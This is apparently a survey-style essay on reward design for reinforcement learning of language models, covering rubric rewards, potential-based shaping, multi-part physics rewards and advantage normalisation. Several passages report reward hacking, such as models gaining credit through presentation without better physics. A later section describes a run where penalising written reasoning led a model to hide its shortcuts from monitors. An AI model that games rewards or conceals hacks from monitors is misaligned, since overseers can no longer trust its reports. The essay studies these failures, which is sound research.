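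Mixing outcome and process rewards can still improve the reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model got both the answer and the reasoning right on 54% of questions after outcome-only training, and on 61% when process scores made up 90% of the reward. Training on process scores alone often led to solutions whose steps looked plausible but contradicted one another.

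### Rubrics for answers that no program can check

Medical advice or a scientific explanation may have no single correct answer to compare with. A rubric divides the judgement into criteria that a language model can check one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward combines weighted criteria:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for advice about chest pain gives 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for asking about medication. A response that does the first and last earns 0.7. With "matches the stored answer" as the only criterion, the formula becomes the correctness-only reward.

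In mathematics, researchers can compare rubric training with answer checking on the same problems. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, aimed at the kinds of lucky solution they had identified. They trained a smaller model to grade whole solutions from 0 to 10 and used its grade in place of the correctness reward. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one verified sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were more detailed.

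Gemini also supplied the training grades and verified the results. Human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher. For a direct comparison, Gemini would need to grade the same solutions without rubrics.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used answer checking for closed problems and rubrics for open ones, and found the combination better than either alone. It also describes LongTraceRL, which uses a rubric for intermediate steps to distinguish among correct responses.

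Open-ended questions make it harder to tell whether a higher score means a better response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in medicine and science by grading responses with stronger models than the grader used in training. When the training grader was weak, scores rose substantially, but the stronger graders didn't confirm the gains. The trained models had learned, for example, to satisfy one part of a two-part criterion and get credit for both.

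A stronger grader reduced this problem but couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses covered more of the listed points, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

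## How added rewards are exploited, and when plain correctness does better

Models have raised their rewards by padding solutions with trivial steps, by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, and by declining questions they could have answered. Each time, the developer had added a reward for something other than a correct answer, though one kind of added reward cannot create an incentive for such behavior.

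### Added rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

For a language model, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The potential, Φ, is any fixed function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of the chance of success from there. Φ must be zero once the episode ends. γ is the task's discount factor for later rewards. Hu and colleagues invoked this potential-based shaping for DIVER, although their bonus doesn't meet the condition.

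In an episode with three steps, the states are s₀ (the question), s₁, s₂ and s₃ (the end). The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Φ(s₃) is zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That depends only on the question, so nothing the model writes can change it. Here are two solutions to the same question with γ = 1:

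| Solution | Φ at the start | Φ after step 1 | Φ after step 2 | Φ at the end | Added rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes well | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Goes badly | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2, 0, −0.1 | −0.3 |

If the better solution ends in a correct answer and the other in a wrong one, their total rewards are 0.7 and −0.3. The difference is 1, the same as under correctness alone.

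Standard GRPO gives each rollout a single total reward and subtracts the group's mean, which would remove the −0.3 and leave the shaping with no effect. Potential-based shaping can help only an algorithm that credits steps separately, because it then learns sooner which steps were good. Setlur and colleagues' progress reward is close to this form. It rewards changes in a fixed prover's chance of success. That chance ends at 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer is correct, so over a whole solution the progress reward only gives correctness more weight.

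Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the developer has to show that case by case. RLCR, for instance, still favours the answer most likely to be right.

### Penalties that change the goal

Suppose a developer subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for every token. A potential that falls by 0.0001 with every token would produce the same deductions, but it would have to return to zero at the end, so the last step would add back the full amount, 0.1 after 1,000 tokens or 0.3 after 3,000. A length penalty does not add the deductions back, because that would defeat its purpose. It can therefore favour a short method over a longer one that is right more often.

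Rewards for fewer turns likewise favour an early success over a later one. The repetition penalty changes the ranking of failures, so when the model can't solve a question, it earns the most reward by giving five different wrong answers.

These terms need their own justification, either as goals in themselves or as means of solving more questions. A length penalty can be defended as a goal if it is well sized, because a shorter answer saves the user time and money. A penalty of 0.0001 per token makes saving 1,000 tokens worth ten percentage points of accuracy, a trade few users would accept for a medical question. A repetition penalty makes sense only as a means, since five different wrong answers have no value in themselves, and should be judged by whether the model solves more questions with it.

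### A five-part reward for physics

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, published in May, ran this kind of test on partial credit. Physics solutions contain units, equations and conservation laws that a program can check, so a more detailed reward looks like free information. Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads both text and images, on 2,268 physics problems with 16 rollouts per question. One run used a binary reward. The other added up five parts:

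- 1 for a correct final answer
- 0.10 for putting an answer in the required box
- 0.15 if the solution contains units and the program recognises all of them
- 0.20 for at least one fraction that an algebra program can parse
- −0.25 if the answer violates a known energy or momentum balance by more than 5%

The program then limited the total to between −1 and 1. These are the accuracies after 60 updates from the same random seed, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the open-ended answers:

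| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Five-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysOlym-A, olympiad problems | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| OlympiadBench, physics problems | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended questions | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| PhyX, 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 73.7% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| PhyX, 3,000 multiple-choice questions | 74.4% | 76.9% | 77.5% |

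The binary reward scored clearly higher than the five-part reward on three of the four open-ended tests, and the two were within a point of each other on every other test. The largest gap, 8.9 points on PhysReason, is also the least reliable. Yang repeated the binary run with two more seeds, and its PhysReason score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The gaps of 6.4 and 4.9 points on the two sets of olympiad problems are more convincing because the standard deviations there were 1.7 and 1.5 points. However, Yang ran the five-part reward only once, so its variation is unknown.

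Yang's explanation starts from group normalisation, which keeps the advantages the same when a reward is rescaled. Extra terms therefore matter when they separate or reorder rollouts. In training, the five-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and in 87% of those pairs both answers were wrong. One of Yang's examples is a problem with the answer 19.6 newtons. The paper misprints some of the advantages under the five-part reward, so the ones below are recalculated from its rewards.

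| Rollout | Binary reward | Advantage | Five-part reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | −1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0 | −1 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No boxed answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.59 |

An answer of 19.8 is off by about 1%, while 42.0 is more than twice the correct value. Yet 42.0 gets less than half the penalty of 19.8 when it is given with units and a fraction. The model can therefore earn extra reward by improving its notation without improving its physics.

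Yang also argues that a binary reward carries the most signal because its normalised advantages have a variance of 1, but dividing by the standard deviation gives every reward a variance of 1. Rewards can differ in how much of that variance separates correct answers from wrong ones. In this example the correct answers lose only 4% of their advantage, so the lighter penalty for well-presented errors is the more plausible cause.

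Capping the reward at 1 probably made matters worse. A correct answer already earns 1, so the bonuses for units and fractions could hardly ever raise its reward, while a wrong answer kept them in full. The five-part reward therefore gave credit for good presentation almost entirely to wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence against that design but much weaker evidence about bonuses reserved for correct answers, and Yang didn't test the five parts separately. The training also filtered out the roughly 22% of questions that the model always or never solved. When every rollout is wrong, a model can learn only from partial credit, so Yang's runs leave out much of the case in which it might have helped.

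### One term can drown out another

A plain reward also suited training a model to judge which of two responses is better. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analysed several reward designs and adopted a binary reward with a strict format check. The judge picks a few relevant criteria, examines both responses against them and gives a verdict. The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 if the output breaks the required format.

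Because the penalties are so far apart, the model learns the format first. Suppose a group of eight contains four correct verdicts, three wrong ones and one malformed output. The mean is −16.25 and the standard deviation about 32, so the advantages are +0.51 for a correct verdict, +0.20 for a wrong one and −2.62 for the malformed output. The update reinforces the wrong verdicts because they are well formed. Once every output follows the format, the format penalty no longer applies and the update depends only on the verdicts. Jiao and colleagues intended this order and describe the reward as a curriculum.

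In other systems the same effect is accidental. *Decomposer* (2026) trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, using a reward with several parts. It notes that when GRPO adds these parts up before normalising, the ones that vary most can dominate the advantage, even if the developer gave the others substantial weight.

Adding rewards before normalising them can also give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by normalising each reward within the group before adding them. If the better of two rollouts wins on one reward and ties on the other, the advantages are −1 and +1. If it wins on both, they are −2 and +2. The paper reports magnitudes of 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different standard deviation, but the ratio is the same. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.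 In a tool-calling task, both the format reward and the correctness reward converged better with GDPO than with GRPO.

Separate normalisation has a cost of its own. Take four rollouts with a bonus of 0.01 for brevity:

| Rollout | Reward | Added first | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.01 | +1.01 | +2 |
| Correct and long | 1.00 | +0.99 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
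| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.01 | −2 |

Normalising the bonus separately removes its small scale, so brevity counts as much as correctness, and a long correct answer gets no more credit than a short wrong one. Applying the weights after normalising fixes this. With a weight of 0.01 on brevity, the advantages return to about ±1. In a group of four correct answers, two short and two long, the advantages would be ±0.01, where ordinary GRPO would give ±1. This version would therefore stop a tiny bonus from causing large updates on questions the model has already mastered, which has been a problem with most of the shaped rewards.

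### Two rewards that pull in opposite directions

Even well-balanced rewards can require opposite changes to the model. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) measured this for a reward that encourages decisive reasoning and another that encourages short answers.

They had noticed that a model's uncertainty about its next token drops more often, and further, in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Their decisiveness score adds up all the drops in entropy from one token to the next, ignoring drops below 0.01, and divides by the logarithm of the reasoning's length. The reward in the opening stage is

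- 1 + 0.3 × score for a correct answer, up to a maximum of 1.5
- 0.1 for a wrong answer
- 0 for an answer the program can't read

Only correct answers can earn the decisiveness bonus. After this stage, training replaces the bonus with a length reward. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter than the group's average earns 1.14, and one that is one standard deviation longer earns 0.86. Wrong answers lose reward for being long but gain nothing for being short.

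The order might matter because the two rewards conflict early in training. Each reward has a gradient, the direction in which it would move the model's parameters. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Before training it was −0.45, so if the gradients are equally large, a joint step makes only 55% as much progress on either reward as a step on that reward alone. Jiang and colleagues explain that early pressure for brevity removes uncertain, exploratory passages, which a model needs before its uncertainty can fall. After the opening stage the cosine was −0.05, presumably because most of what remained to cut was redundant, and by the end of training it was +0.02.

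Training on both rewards from the start gave an average accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 68.4% for training in two stages. The gap is large, but staging also gave Jiang and colleagues an extra chance to choose a good model, because they picked the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy at the end of each stage. Their theorem on the conflict fits the measurements only roughly. It implies that the gradients oppose each other while any unresolved exploratory tokens remain, which is hard to reconcile with a positive cosine at the end.

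The decisiveness score counts falls in entropy but ignores rises, so a model could earn more by wavering. If entropy goes from 1 to 0 and stays there, the falls add up to 1. If it goes from 1 to 0, back to 1 and down to 0 again, they add up to 2. Potential-based shaping would subtract the rises, making both totals 1. The cap limits what a model can gain by wavering, but it may also stop the bonus from distinguishing between correct solutions. In a 5,000-token solution, falls totalling about 14 (in natural-log units) are enough to reach the maximum, an average of less than 0.003 per token. If most correct solutions exceed that, they all earn 1.5.

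Still, Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy and shorter responses than ordinary GRPO produced in four models, all trained on GSM8K. A shaped reward can therefore outperform a reward for correctness alone, at least when only correct answers receive it and the developer introduces its parts in an order that works.

### Penalising what a model writes

An added reward term can also change what a model reports about its behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. Google's October account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

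The model could avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Suppose an honest attempt passes the check 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.8. The expected reward is then 0.4 for an honest attempt, 0.2 for a shortcut the model mentions, and 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention. The penalty makes an honest attempt more rewarding than a mentioned shortcut, but the model still earns the most by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it.

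Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

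If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while open hacks fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a dramatic improvement while the model cheated more often. Dragan and Popa cite this as one reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

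Other companies have made the same mistake, with less clear effects. OpenAI investigated one such accident and presented evidence that it had not made the model harder to monitor through its reasoning. The safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning). Redwood was more critical of repeated accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It warned that misleading reasoning could cause developers to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error, and that later models could learn to reason misleadingly if they learn from such reasoning.

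Rewards for sound steps also score the written reasoning, so they carry a similar risk. A model may learn to write steps that a grader scores highly while it reaches the answer in some other way.

### What each safeguard prevents

Developers mainly use four safeguards when they add a term to the correctness reward:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | Wrong answers earning the bonus | DIVER did worse when wrong answers could earn the bonus |
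| Cap | A bonus outweighing a large loss of accuracy | Mostly arithmetic |
| Staging | One reward blocking what another needs early in training | ERR+ reached 68.4% in stages and 62.6% jointly |
| Separate normalisation | Different combinations of rewards getting the same advantage | Both rewards converged better in GDPO's tool-calling task |

Gating on correctness has the best support, because both Yang's result and DIVER's favor it. But it doesn't work for abstention or calibration, where the reward is meant to change what happens when the model would be wrong. A reward for "I don't know" would never be given if it required a correct answer. Those rewards need their terms balanced against each other instead, as in Tan and colleagues' conditions for confidence. Gating also gives no signal on questions where every rollout fails.

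A gate does not guarantee accuracy either. If a correct answer earns between 1 and 1 + b and a wrong one earns 0, a method that gets the full bonus earns more on average than one that gets none whenever its accuracy is more than 1/(1 + b) times as high. DIVER's bonus is at most 0.065, so a model can give up about 6% of its correct answers for the bonus without lowering its average reward. In the opening stage of ERR+, where a wrong answer earns 0.1 and the bonus can reach 0.5, a decisive method that is right 65% of the time can earn slightly more than a hesitant one that is always right. Developers should therefore cap the bonus according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose. A cap offers less protection under GRPO, because normalisation enlarges even a small bonus when all the answers are correct.

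Yang's cap applied to the total reward, which removed the bonuses from correct answers but left them on wrong ones. DIVER caps only the bonus, so a correct answer always keeps its full reward advantage over a wrong one.

Evidence for staging extends beyond ERR+ to other kinds of reward. Staging also helped KARL avoid the abstention trap and improved the video-editing agent. The reward used in each stage matters, though, since KARL failed when its first stage was purely binary.

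Normalising each reward separately changes how an algorithm combines scores, but it doesn't stop a model from raising a score by cheating. For a small length term, there is more direct evidence for Arora and Zanette's simpler change of not dividing by the standard deviation, since accuracy fell sharply when they kept the division. But without the division, a reward that varies widely still dominates the others, so a developer who combines several rewards has to put them on comparable scales first.
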